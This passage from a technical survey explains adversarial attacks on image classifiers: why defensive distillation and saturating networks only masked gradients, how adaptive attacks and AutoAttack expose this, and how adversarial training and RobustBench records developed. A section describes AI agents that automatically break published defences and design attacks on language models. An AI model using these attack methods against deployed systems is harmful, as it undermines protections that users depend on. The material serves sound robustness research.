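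For confident predictions, however, a higher temperature can make the Jacobian larger. With two classes, the formula multiplies the derivative of the gap between the logits by p(1 − p)/T, where p is the probability of one class. If the gap is 10, this factor is about 0.00005 at T = 1 and 0.02 at T = 10, so the Jacobian would be about 400 times larger at the higher temperature if the logits stayed the same. But training adjusts the logits to the temperature, and the temperature returns to 1 before anyone uses the network. Papernot and colleagues assumed that the weights would retain the low sensitivity learned at the high temperature, and wrote that this needed further analysis.

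They had also rejected double backpropagation as a defence, arguing that small derivatives at the training images constrain a network only very close to those images. The same objection applies to their own argument about the Jacobian.

### A drop from 96% to under 1%

They tested the defence with the saliency map attack, which could change at most 112 pixel values per image. For each dataset, they took 100 test images and tried to make the network classify each one as each of the nine wrong classes. The table gives the share of these 900 attempts that succeeded.

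| Temperature | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 10 | 6.78% | 47.56% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Accuracy on clean images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points at every temperature. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel tested a second attack in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*. The fast gradient sign method with ε = 0.3 fooled an ordinary MNIST network on 88.03% of digits and a network distilled at T = 100 on fewer than 1.5%.

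The original paper already contained a sign of the real cause. Papernot and colleagues measured the average size of the gradient on each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. It was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 8 images on the ordinary network and for 7,908 on the one distilled at T = 100. They took this as evidence that distillation had made the network smoother, but they did their calculations with 32-bit numbers, which lose precision below about 10⁻³⁸ and can't represent anything smaller than about 10⁻⁴⁵ except zero.

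### Logits a hundred times too large

Carlini and Wagner worked out in August 2016 why the attacks had failed. During training, the softmax divides every logit by T, so the network learns logits about T times larger. At test time the division stops, but the logits stay large. The absolute values of the logits added up to an average of 5.8 on an ordinary network and 482, or 83 times as much, on a network distilled at T = 100.

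Suppose an ordinary network with two classes gives the correct class a logit 5 higher than the wrong one. The wrong class then has a probability of 0.0067, and the derivative of the loss with respect to each logit also has magnitude 0.0067. In a distilled network, the gap between the logits could be 500. The softmax at T = 100 divides this gap by 100, which brings it back to 5, so training proceeds normally. At T = 1, the probability of the wrong class is about 7 × 10⁻²¹⁸, which rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, and the derivatives at the logits become zero too. Backpropagation multiplies these derivatives by the Jacobians of the layers below, so the derivative for every pixel is also zero.

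None of this makes the network harder to fool. The boundary between two classes is where their logits are equal, and multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't move it. An attacker can also undo the effect by dividing the logits by T before the softmax. Carlini and Wagner report that L-BFGS no longer fails with this correction. Replacing the cross-entropy with the logit difference from Carlini and Wagner's own attacks also works, because that difference is computed without the softmax.

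The saliency map attack has a logit version and a probability version. Its inventors had recommended the logit version but, according to Carlini and Wagner, tested distillation with the probability version. The logit version fails on distilled networks too, because their larger logits magnify its flaw of giving weight to classes that have no chance of being the answer.

Carlini and Wagner trained their own distilled networks at T = 100 and attacked them with their three methods. Every attack succeeded on every image. The table gives the average distortion for a randomly chosen target class.

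| Measure | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L-infinity | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation had "added almost no value". That is fair for MNIST, where the L2 distortion rose by a quarter, but on CIFAR-10 it rose by about 80%, to 0.60, though a change of that size is still hard to see. Papernot and colleagues had estimated that an attacker would need to change an average of 14.08% of an MNIST digit's pixels, or about 110, but Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack needed to change only 19.

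They also repeated the temperature experiment on MNIST. As T rose from 1 to 100, the saliency map attack succeeded less often, just as before. But the average distortion that their L2 attack needed had almost no correlation with the temperature (−0.05), so raising the temperature had not moved the adversarial examples any further from the original images.

### Targeted and untargeted gradients

The fast gradient sign method also fails on a distilled network because the gradient is zero, so dividing the logits by T should have made the attack work. But Carlini and Wagner found that distillation still worked against this attack after the division, and wrote that they could not explain why. Rounding can't be the reason once the logits have been divided. The attack's single step may point in a poor direction on these networks, but nobody in this exchange tested that.

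Andrew Ross and Finale Doshi-Velez had noticed that a targeted version of the fast gradient sign method fools distilled networks while the untargeted version does not. Katzir and Elovici (2019), in *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, explained this using the derivative of cross-entropy with respect to each logit, which is the class's probability, minus 1 if that class is the label used in the loss. In an untargeted attack, the label is the true class. A distilled network gives that class a probability of almost exactly 1, so its derivative is about 1 − 1 = 0, and the derivatives for the other classes are about 0 − 0 = 0. In a targeted attack, the label is the class the attacker chose. Its probability is almost 0, so its derivative is about 0 − 1 = −1, the largest possible magnitude.

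Katzir and Elovici confirmed the difference on networks that separate two MNIST digits. But their derivation doesn't cover the case with divided logits, and it seems to conflict with the failure of L-BFGS, which is also a targeted attack. The software may explain this conflict, because a program that first computes the target's probability and rounds it to zero can lose the gradient, while one that does the subtraction directly keeps it.

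They also trained a single network without distillation, using a high temperature and the ordinary labels, and then set the temperature to 1. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, it was about as accurate as a distilled network and resisted the attacks about as well. The apparent protection therefore came from the scale of the logits, and the soft labels contributed little or nothing.

Katzir and Elovici argued that no defence can block targeted attacks without destroying the network's ability to learn, because training and targeted attacks rely on the same gradient. This doesn't follow, because a gradient gives the direction in which to move an image but not the distance to the boundary. Networks with a small Lipschitz constant can still be trained using their gradients, and it is guaranteed that no attack within a certain radius can change the label.

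### Saturating networks

A second defence changed the network's units. In *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, Nayebi and Ganguli (2017) accepted the linear explanation and tried to make networks less linear. They took the idea from neurons, whose branching dendrites contain many switch-like parts. Because of these parts, a neuron can simply add together only about ten to a few hundred inputs, so an attacker could not combine thousands of tiny changes.

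A unit is saturated when its output no longer responds to small changes in its input. A sigmoid unit, σ(h) = 1/(1 + exp(−h)), saturates near 0 and near 1, and a ReLU saturates at 0. Nayebi and Ganguli pushed units into these flat regions by adding a penalty to the training loss:

λ Σ φ(h), summed over all units in all layers, including the logits

Here h is a unit's input and φ measures how far the unit is from saturation. For a ReLU, φ(h) is max(0, h), the unit's own output. For a sigmoid, it is the slope σ(h)(1 − σ(h)), which is highest at h = 0 and falls towards zero on both sides. They had to increase λ gradually from zero during training.

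They compared the saturated networks with ordinary ones and with networks trained on fast gradient sign examples. The table gives accuracy on clean MNIST digits, then on digits perturbed by the fast gradient sign method with ε = 0.25.

| Network | Ordinary training | Trained on adversarial examples | Saturated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 97.6%, 0% | 92.27%, 81.71% | 97.01%, 94.43% |
| ReLU | 98.1%, 0.41% | 92.29%, 91.04% | 95.24%, 94.59% |
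| Convolutional | 99.35%, 5.62% | 99.32%, 83.83% | 99.33%, 98.45% |

The saturated networks did best under attack in all three rows, although they had not been trained on adversarial examples. Nayebi and Ganguli knew that a single-step attack was a weak test, so they also tried targeted attacks with many steps. L-BFGS failed in most cases after 1,000 steps. Gradient descent with the Adam optimiser could not get a certain 3 classified as a 7 even after 30 million steps, while ten steps or fewer were usually enough to fool ordinary networks.

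The attack's failure after 30 million steps was a warning sign. The attack as described put no limit on distortion, so it could have turned the 3 into a real 7, and the network labels almost all real 7s correctly. Images with the target label certainly existed, and the attack failed because the search could not find them.

Their analysis of the network's geometry has a similar weakness. When they moved in a straight line from an image of one class to an image of another, the ordinary network's output changed smoothly, while the saturated network's output stayed flat over long stretches and then jumped. They inferred that an attacker following the gradient would struggle to cross the flat parts. That is probably right, but the difficulty of the search doesn't measure the distance from an image to the nearest jump.

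Another of their arguments doesn't depend on hiding the gradient. The saturated networks had a few large weights and many close to zero. If no pixel can change by more than ε, an attacker can shift a weighted sum by at most ε times the total of the absolute weights. For n weights whose vector has length 1, that total is √n if they are all equal, but only 1 if all but one are zero. Concentrated weights are therefore harder to exploit under an L-infinity limit. They don't help under L2, where the largest possible shift depends only on the vector's length, and they make an L0 attack easier because changing one pixel can shift the sum a lot.

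### Gradients of exactly zero

Brendel and Bethge (2017) replied within weeks in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*. They trained their own networks with the saturation penalty and found that, in the sigmoid network, more than 98% of the gradient's entries were exactly zero, and the others were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than in an ordinary network. For 97.9% of the images, every entry was zero. The sign of zero is zero, so the fast gradient sign method returned those images unchanged. On the remaining images, it succeeded 62% of the time.

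When a sigmoid unit has an input of 40, for example, its output is so close to 1 that a 32-bit number stores it as exactly 1, and the slope σ(1 − σ) becomes 1 × 0 = 0. To get a usable gradient, Brendel and Bethge reduced the gain of the sigmoids, the factor that multiplies their inputs, while computing it. With a tenth of the gain, the input becomes 4, the output is 0.98 and σ(1 − σ) is 0.018, which is large enough to use. They then added the resulting perturbation to the image and gave it to the original network with its full gain. In the ReLU network, the softmax was saturated, so they scaled down its inputs, as one would for a distilled network.

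| Saturated network | Clean accuracy | Fast gradient sign, original gradient | Fast gradient sign, repaired gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 97.2% | 96.6% | 1.7% |
| ReLU | 98.1% | 98.0% | 8.4% |

The attack, the distortion limit and the networks were the same in the last two columns, and only the way the gradient was calculated differed. Brendel and Bethge didn't have the original code, so they could not be sure that the same repair would work on the original networks, and they did not test a convolutional network. They argued that the defenders now had to show that their own result was not a rounding error.

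### What an attack can prove

If an attack with a given ε fools a network on 30 of 100 images, the true robust accuracy is at most 70%, and a better attack might lower that upper bound. An attack that often fails gives an upper bound too high to be useful. If a proof guarantees the correct label on 40 of the images, the true robust accuracy is at least 40%. Carlini and Wagner describe attacks as giving an upper bound and proofs as giving a lower bound. They note that proofs are much harder to carry out and that, in 2016, every attempt had required approximations.

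The strength of the attack still matters when testing current networks. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists ImageNet classifiers tested at ε = 4/255 with 100 steps of projected gradient descent and with AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks. One network's accuracy was 48.4% under projected gradient descent and 42.4% under AutoAttack. Another's was 46.0% and 43.1%, so the stronger test reversed their order.

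Some simple checks can expose a failed search without any better attack:

- With no limit on distortion, accuracy under attack should fall to nearly zero. The saturated networks would have failed this check.
- Many small steps should do at least as well as a single large one with the same ε.
- A white-box attack should do at least as well as a black-box one.

If a network fails any of these checks, the attack needs to be fixed before its results can be used as evidence that the network is robust. A network that passes all of them may still have adversarial examples that the attack missed.

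The third check requires an attack that doesn't use the defended network's gradient, such as a transfer attack. Carlini and Wagner computed adversarial examples on an ordinary network and gave them to a distilled one. They varied κ, the margin by which the target class's logit had to exceed every other logit on the ordinary network. Between two ordinary MNIST networks, each trained on half of the data, the transfer rate rose steadily with κ and came close to 100% at κ = 20. From an ordinary to a distilled network, it reached 100% at κ = 40. The attacker never computes a gradient on the distilled network, so the size of that network's logits makes no difference. Katzir and Elovici report that the inventors of distillation also attacked a distilled network through an undistilled substitute, and that most of the examples worked.

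Carlini and Wagner recommended that anyone proposing a defence show that high-confidence adversarial examples from an undefended network don't transfer to the defended one. This test is a useful minimum, but passing it is weak evidence of robustness, because two networks can have decision boundaries in different places and each have its own adversarial examples, as the low transfer rates between the first MNIST networks showed.

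### Adaptive attacks

Distillation and saturation both failed because of rounding, but a defence can spoil the gradient in many other ways. Rounding the pixels to a few brightness levels gives a derivative of zero almost everywhere. Random noise inside the network changes the gradient on every run, and a long chain of cleaning steps can make the gradient inaccurate or impractical to compute. An attacker has to get around each of these problems differently, so no single attack is a sufficient test. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it tests.

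In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner studied nine defences accepted at that year's International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), seven of the nine relied on what the three researchers called obfuscated gradients instead of real robustness, and the researchers' adaptive attacks got around all seven. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner had already evaded ten methods for detecting adversarial examples.

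The 2018 survey was widely read, but many researchers did not apply its lesson. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* recounts that in 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues tested thirteen defences published since 2018 and broke all of them with similar strategies. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that later analyses have shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective, and names gradient masking and obfuscation as the most common reasons for incorrect claims of robustness.

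Part of the problem is that defenders have little reason to attack their own work hard, and a results table doesn't show whether a defence did well because it was strong or because the attack was weak. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues published a checklist for evaluating defences, which *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises. The checklist includes adaptive attacks, several different kinds of attack, and evidence that each attack ran until it stopped improving.

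### AutoAttack

Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein turned part of that advice into a fixed procedure in 2020. Their AutoAttack runs four attacks with settings that the user doesn't have to choose, which removes one way of making an attack look weak. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* lists the four:

- APGD, the version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size, with cross-entropy and no target.
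- APGD aimed at chosen classes, with a loss called the difference of logits ratio.
- A targeted version of the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, which looks for the smallest change that crosses a boundary.
- Square Attack, which tries random square-shaped changes, keeps those that help, and needs no gradient.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

The difference of logits ratio is unaffected by the scaling of logits that distillation relies on to hide the gradient. In its simplest form, for an image that the network classifies correctly, it divides the correct class's lead over the runner-up by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, and the attack tries to lower the result. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give 1/2, as do logits of 200, 100 and 0, because multiplying the logits by a constant changes neither this loss nor its gradient. Square Attack covers cases in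 which the gradient is useless for some other reason. If it succeeds on images where both versions of APGD failed, gradient masking is a likely cause.

AutoAttack is the standard tool of RobustBench, the main public ranking of robust classifiers, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). AutoAttack has made results comparable because every defence faces the same attacks with the same settings.

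AutoAttack runs the same attacks on every defence, so it is not adaptive. It isn't adjusted for a system that rejects suspicious images, or for a cleaning step whose gradient needs a better approximation. Such adjustments can change the result greatly. The measured robust accuracy of the purifier DiffPure fell by more than a third when Lee and Kim computed the gradient more accurately. A low score under AutoAttack is enough to refute a claim of robustness, but a defence with a high score still needs to be tested with an attack designed for it.

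### AI agents that attack defences

An expert used to have to build an adaptive attack for each defence, and breaking a single defence was rarely enough for a paper. Researchers have therefore begun to test whether AI agents can build these attacks. Carlini and colleagues started with more than 600,000 papers, discarded the many defences whose code no longer ran, and collected 51 implementations of defences from 46 papers. They added 24 simplified defences from an online course on evaluating robustness.

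The agent receives the defence's code, 1,000 images and a limit on distortion (an L-infinity ε of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and 0.3 for MNIST). It must return 1,000 perturbed images without human help. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the perturbed images is less than half its accuracy on clean images. The agent works in four stages, modelled on how a person would proceed. The table shows the number of defences, out of 51, for which each model completed each stage.

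| Stage | o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the defence correctly | 18 | 15 | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 14 | 12 | 22 |
| Make a single gradient sign step work | 9 | 8 | 13 |
| Make repeated steps work | 3 | 6 | 11 |

Many of the agents' failures had nothing to do with robustness. The agents broke none of the 16 defences written in an early version of TensorFlow, mostly because they kept calling functions that this version doesn't have. Gradient masking mattered in the later stages. In one case, the agent replaced a step that had no derivative with an invented gradient that just added up the input pixels. When a defence's gradient did not point in a useful direction, the agents never found the right repair.

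Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 simplified defences but only 6 of the 51 real ones. An attempt on one defence cost between about 50 cents and four dollars.

In the published version of the benchmark, from July 2025, Carlini and colleagues report higher success rates. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences, and their best combination of agents broke 37% of them and 87% of the simplified ones. These results are well over a year old, and newer models would probably do better. But even a perfect attacker can't be expected to break 100% of the defences, because the collection includes a few versions of adversarial training, and a truly robust network may keep more than half of its accuracy under any attack. Breaking an implementation also doesn't always show that the defence itself fails, since some of the implementations are simplified or may use poor settings.

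Agents can also invent attacks instead of only adapting known ones. In *Claudini* (2026), agents working without human help designed attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. *Claudini* argues that every new defence should be tested against at least this kind of automated search.

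## Training on adversarial examples

Adversarial training is the early defence that has kept most of its measured robustness under adaptive attacks. At each step, the training program computes adversarial examples for the current network, gives them the labels of the original images, and adjusts the weights so that the network classifies them correctly. The adjusted network has different adversarial examples, so the program computes new ones at the next step.

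### How it differs from augmentation and noise

Ordinary data augmentation also trains a network on altered images, such as shifted or mirrored copies, but these changes are likely to occur in use. Adversarial examples rarely occur by chance, but they are useful because they expose the current network's mistakes. Szegedy and colleagues called ordinary augmentation statistically inefficient because the copies of an image are highly correlated and come from the same distribution throughout training, whatever the network has already learned. They compared training on adversarial examples to hard-negative mining, a computer vision practice in which a model is retrained with extra weight on the examples it gets wrong.

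Training on random noise is a poor substitute for training on adversarial examples. The noise has an average effect of zero on a unit's weighted sum, so many noisy copies are no harder to classify than the original, and some are easier. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one maxout network on MNIST digits with 0.25 randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel, and another with a value drawn uniformly from between −0.25 and 0.25 added to each pixel. The networks misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of fast gradient sign examples with ε = 0.25, respectively, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise. Gu and Rigazio had found that noise slightly increased the smallest distortion that fooled a network, but the increase was too small to make a difference at ε = 0.25.

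### The first aim was better accuracy

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues trained networks on adversarial examples to improve accuracy on ordinary images. L-BFGS was too slow to produce a fresh set at every training step, so they kept a pool of adversarial examples, continually replaced a random part of it, and mixed the pool into the training data. A network with two layers of 100 units reached a test error below 1.2% on MNIST, compared with 1.6% for a network of that size trained with weight decay alone and about 1.3% with dropout, which switches off random units during training. Szegedy and colleagues described the experiment as preliminary and did not report whether the network had become harder to fool.

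The fast gradient sign method removed the need for a pool. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on the mixed loss

αJ(θ, x, y) + (1 − α)J(θ, x + ε sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)), y)

where the first term is the ordinary loss and the second is the loss on the perturbed image. They set α to 0.5, their first guess, and kept it because it worked. The backward pass for the first term also provides the gradient needed for the perturbation, so a training step takes only about twice as much computation as usual.

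The mixed loss lowered the test error of a maxout network with 240 units per layer from 0.94% to 0.84%. This difference of ten digits out of 10,000 could be chance. The evidence is stronger for a larger network with 1,600 units per layer, whose error was 1.14% with ordinary training and averaged 0.782% over five runs with adversarial training. That average was the best published result for methods that ignore how the pixels are arranged, although another method's 0.79% was statistically indistinguishable from it.

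Adversarial training also cut the network's error rate on fast gradient sign examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, but its average confidence in the remaining mistakes was still 81.4%. The new network misclassified 19.6% of examples made for the original network, slightly more than the 17.9% for examples made with its own gradient. A white-box attack should work at least as well as one made for another network, so this is a sign of mild gradient masking. The true error rate under attack was at least 19.6%, and nobody had yet tried an attack with many steps.

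### A penalty that fades as the margin grows

For a linear classifier, the effect of adversarial training has an exact formula. In logistic regression with labels y of 1 and −1, the worst perturbation lowers y(wᵀx + b) by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Training on that perturbation therefore minimises

log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(wᵀx + b)))

This resembles L1 weight decay, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss, but here the penalty is inside the exponential. Suppose ε‖w‖₁ is 2. If an image has a margin y(wᵀx + b) of 1, the perturbation raises its loss from 0.31 to 1.31. If the margin is 10, the loss rises by only about 0.0003. Once the margin is large enough, the penalty almost disappears, whereas weight decay keeps shrinking the weights.

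Weight decay overestimates the damage from a perturbation even more in a deep network, because it counts the worst case for every unit, and no single perturbation could cause all of them at once. Goodfellow and colleagues got good results from adversarial training with ε = 0.25, but an L1 penalty on the first layer with a coefficient of only 0.0025 left the network stuck at more than 5% error on its training data. Smaller coefficients did not improve test accuracy.

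A linear classifier gains little from adversarial training because it cannot keep its output constant around each training image and still give different outputs for different images. A network with a large enough hidden layer can do both. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore argued that criticism of deep networks was misdirected, since these networks could at least represent a robust function if the training procedure encouraged it.

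### Perturbing the pixels or the hidden layers

The two early papers differ on where to add the perturbation. Szegedy and colleagues kept a separate pool of adversarial examples for each layer, made by perturbing that layer's outputs, and used it to train the layers above. Only this method gave them an improvement, and examples for the higher layers seemed much more useful than those for the input. Goodfellow and colleagues found that perturbing the input alone was usually better.

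They attributed the difference to the kind of unit. Szegedy and colleagues had used sigmoid units, whose outputs stay between 0 and 1, while the outputs of ReLU and maxout units have no upper limit. Suppose a ReLU unit has an output of 2 and the training program may change it by 0.25. If training multiplies the unit's incoming weights and bias by 100 and divides its outgoing weights by 100, every prediction stays the same, but the unit's output is now 200 and a change of 0.25 has a hundredth of its former effect. This rescaling lowers the loss under attack without making the network any more robust to changes in the pixels. It isn't possible at the input, where the range of pixel values is fixed.

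The explanation accounts for only part of the disagreement. On a network with saturating units, Goodfellow and colleagues found that perturbing the hidden layers did about as well as perturbing the input, but no better. They also tried rotating the vector of activations. Rotation changes larger activations by a larger amount, so the network can't make it harmless by scaling them up. Training with rotations improved accuracy, but much less than perturbing the pixels did. Perturbing the last hidden layer never gave their best results, because only a linear layer and a softmax follow it, and these cannot learn to resist the perturbations.

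These comparisons judged the layers by accuracy on clean images, but *Learning with a Strong Adversary* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2015) compared them by robustness. It dropped the ordinary term from the mixed loss, so networks trained only on perturbed images, and tried the same approach on a hidden layer. The table gives accuracy on clean images and under a one-step attack towards the nearest linearised boundary. The perturbations had an L2 size of 1.5 on MNIST and 0.5 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 networks used batch normalisation.

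| Training | MNIST, clean | MNIST, attacked | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.7% | 7.4% | 88.7% | 73.8% |
| Mixed loss | 99.1% | 83.6% | 88.6% | 75.4% |
| Perturbed images only | 99.0% | 86.2% | 89.0% | 75.9% |
| Perturbed hidden layer | 98.6% | 64.6% | 83.2% | 57.4% |

Perturbing the hidden layer did worst of the three adversarial methods on both datasets, and on CIFAR-10 it did worse than ordinary training. The MNIST networks differed in size, which may explain some of the gap there. The attack was also weak. Carlini and Wagner later fooled an undefended CIFAR-10 network with an average L2 change of 0.17, so the 73.8% accuracy reported for ordinary training at 0.5 is almost certainly far too high.

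Huang and colleagues explained that a small change to the pixels caused a much larger change at the hidden layer than it had been trained to handle. Sabour and colleagues showed in the same month how large this effect can be. They changed a photograph almost invisibly and gave it nearly the same deep representation as an unrelated one. Training on small hidden perturbations does nothing to stop the layers below from magnifying a change in the pixels. It may also train the network on activations that no image near the original can produce.

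Researchers later revived the idea as latent adversarial training, with better results. In 2024, Stephen Casper and colleagues used it to fine-tune image and text models against attacks not used in training. It usually gave higher accuracy on clean data and more robustness to those attacks than perturbing the input did. They aimed to protect against failures that the developer can't anticipate, rather than to resist every pixel change within a known epsilon.

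### Training as a min-max problem

Huang and colleagues also wrote down the objective that most later work uses:

minimise over θ the average of max J(θ, x + δ, y), with the maximum taken over all δ of size ε or less

The inner maximisation is an attack that searches for the perturbation with the highest loss on each image. Training is the outer minimisation, which adjusts the weights θ to keep that highest loss low. Accuracy on ordinary images is part of the aim only because the unperturbed image is one of the inputs that the network must classify correctly.

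The same month, Uri Shaham, Yutaro Yamada and Sahand Negahban published a similar formulation in *Understanding Adversarial Training* (2015). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues published the best-known version in June 2017, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They replaced the one-step attacks of the earlier work with projected gradient descent.

A natural worry about this objective is that the worst perturbation changes whenever the weights do. Goodfellow and colleagues had noted that the sign function has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so their training could not take into account how the attacker would respond to new weights. A result known as Danskin's theorem removes this problem under certain conditions. If δ* is the worst perturbation for the current weights, the derivative of the maximum loss with respect to the weights is

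∇θ J(θ, x + δ*, y)

with δ* treated as a constant. The training program can therefore find the perturbation, hold it fixed, and train on the perturbed image as if it were an ordinary one. Huang and colleagues proved a similar result that holds almost everywhere.

Both results hold only if the attack finds the true maximum, which no attack on a deep network is guaranteed to do. Mądry and colleagues also point out that ReLU networks don't meet the theorem's smoothness conditions. As evidence that the method works anyway, they report that the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training.

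They ran projected gradient descent from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images to see how close it came to the maximum loss. The peaks it found were far apart, with perturbations almost at right angles to each other, but their losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack based only on gradients would find much better peaks. These results don't rule out a rare, much higher peak, so the training gives no proof of robustness. But later tests suggest that the conjecture was roughly right. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, report that AutoAttack typically lowers accuracy by only about one percentage point more than 40 steps of projected gradient descent.

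### Why one step is not enough

Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on fast gradient sign examples with a large ε had no robustness to projected gradient descent and also classified ordinary images poorly.

For example, suppose an attacker may change one pixel by up to 0.3 in either direction, and the loss at the pixel's original value rises as that value increases. A one-step attack tries only +0.3, so training can lower the loss there while leaving it high at +0.15 or −0.3. Training can also change the slope at the original value so that the attack tries an end of the range where the loss is already low. The one-step attack then fails, although the network still has an adversarial example within the limit.

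A related problem is label leaking, which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio described in 2016. The fast gradient sign method uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, and the perturbation is so regular that a network can learn to infer the label from it. Such a network can be more accurate on adversarial examples than on clean images. Mądry and colleagues describe the problem more generally as overfitting to the restricted set of examples that a one-step attack produces. The problem is less serious at small ε, because the loss is close enough to linear that one step finds nearly the same perturbation as many steps would.

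In May 2017, Florian Tramèr and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples made for other, fixed networks to the training data. The network being trained cannot weaken these examples by distorting its own gradient. Tramèr and colleagues intended the method to protect against transferred examples, but Mądry and colleagues report that projected gradient descent with access to the resulting networks' weights still reliably fooled them.

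Testing only with one-step attacks had also hidden the weakness of earlier defences. Mądry and colleagues give the example of Shaham and colleagues, who reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. An attacker who can change each pixel by just over 0.5 can turn every image the same uniform grey, so no classifier could be that accurate at ε = 0.7.

### Robust networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10

For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues trained with 40 attack steps of size 0.01 and a perturbation limit ε of 0.3. For CIFAR-10, they used seven steps of size 2/255 and an ε of 8/255. Each attack began at a random point within the limit. The table gives the accuracy of the two networks.

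| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| Fast gradient sign | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| Projected gradient descent, strongest setting | 89.3% | 45.8% |
| Carlini and Wagner's loss | 94.0% | 46.8% |
| Projected gradient descent on a separately trained copy | 95.7% | 64.2% |

An ordinarily trained network of the MNIST design classified only 6.4% of fast gradient sign examples correctly. The strongest attack on the adversarially trained MNIST network used 100 steps and 20 random starts. Accuracy was 93.2% against an attack with 40 steps and one start, so testing with only that attack would have overestimated the network's accuracy by four percentage points. On CIFAR-10, testing with the fast gradient sign method alone would have overestimated accuracy by ten points.

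Adversarial training reduced accuracy on unaltered images slightly on MNIST, where an ordinary network reached 99.2%, and much more on CIFAR-10, where an ordinary network reached 95.2%. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network made nearly three times as many mistakes on unaltered images as the ordinary one, and it still misclassified more than half of the attacked images. Mądry and colleagues called this robustness significant but "far from satisfactory".

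Robustness also required larger networks. A robust classifier must separate the whole box of allowed changes around each training image, which can require a much more complicated boundary than separating the images alone. When Mądry and colleagues trained their smallest networks against projected gradient descent, the networks gave every image the same label, although they could learn the task well from ordinary images. Repeatedly doubling the size of the MNIST network lowered the loss on adversarial examples. Kurakin and colleagues had also noticed that size mattered on ImageNet, but their networks did not resist attacks with many steps.

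### The records on RobustBench

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) accepts only defences that have usable gradients and classify images without randomness or an optimisation loop. Defences that break these rules often make attacks harder without making the network much more robust. The table shows how CIFAR-10 results have improved at an L-infinity ε of 8/255. Robust accuracy is the lowest accuracy that any known attack has produced.

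| Year | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | Ordinary | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| 2019 | Projected gradient descent | 87.03% | 49.25% |
| 2019 | TRADES loss | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2020 | Larger network | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 2020 | The same network, extra images | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2023 | Synthetic images from a better diffusion model | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | More synthetic images and a larger network | 93.68% | 73.71% |

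The TRADES loss adds to the ordinary loss a term that penalises differences between the predictions for an image and for its perturbed copy. A weight on this term lets the developer trade clean accuracy for robustness. In 2020, extra training images improved both, raising the clean accuracy of one network design by almost six percentage points and its robust accuracy by almost nine.

The 73.71% was achieved by Bartoldson and colleagues' network, which ranks first on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the best network on RobustBench has a robust accuracy of 42.66% and a clean accuracy of 75.22%, after training with 50 million synthetic images. The best ImageNet network has a robust accuracy of 59.68% and a clean accuracy of 78.62%, but its robust accuracy is measured at an ε of 4/255, half the value used for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

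One-step training has also become usable. In 2020, Eric Wong, Leslie Rice and Zico Kolter trained a CIFAR-10 network using the fast gradient sign method, starting each perturbation from a random point within the limit. The network has a robust accuracy of 43.21%, six percentage points below the 2019 network trained with projected gradient descent, but its training needs far less computation.

The record network's clean accuracy is about one percentage point below the ordinary network's in the table, but this comparison understates the loss. The ordinary network is smaller and had no extra images, and Bartoldson and colleagues put the best clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about 100%. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still describes a modest loss of clean accuracy as a common trade-off. Some systems reduce the loss by combining a robust network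 with an ordinary one. One such system has a clean accuracy of 95.19% and a robust accuracy of 69.71% on CIFAR-10.

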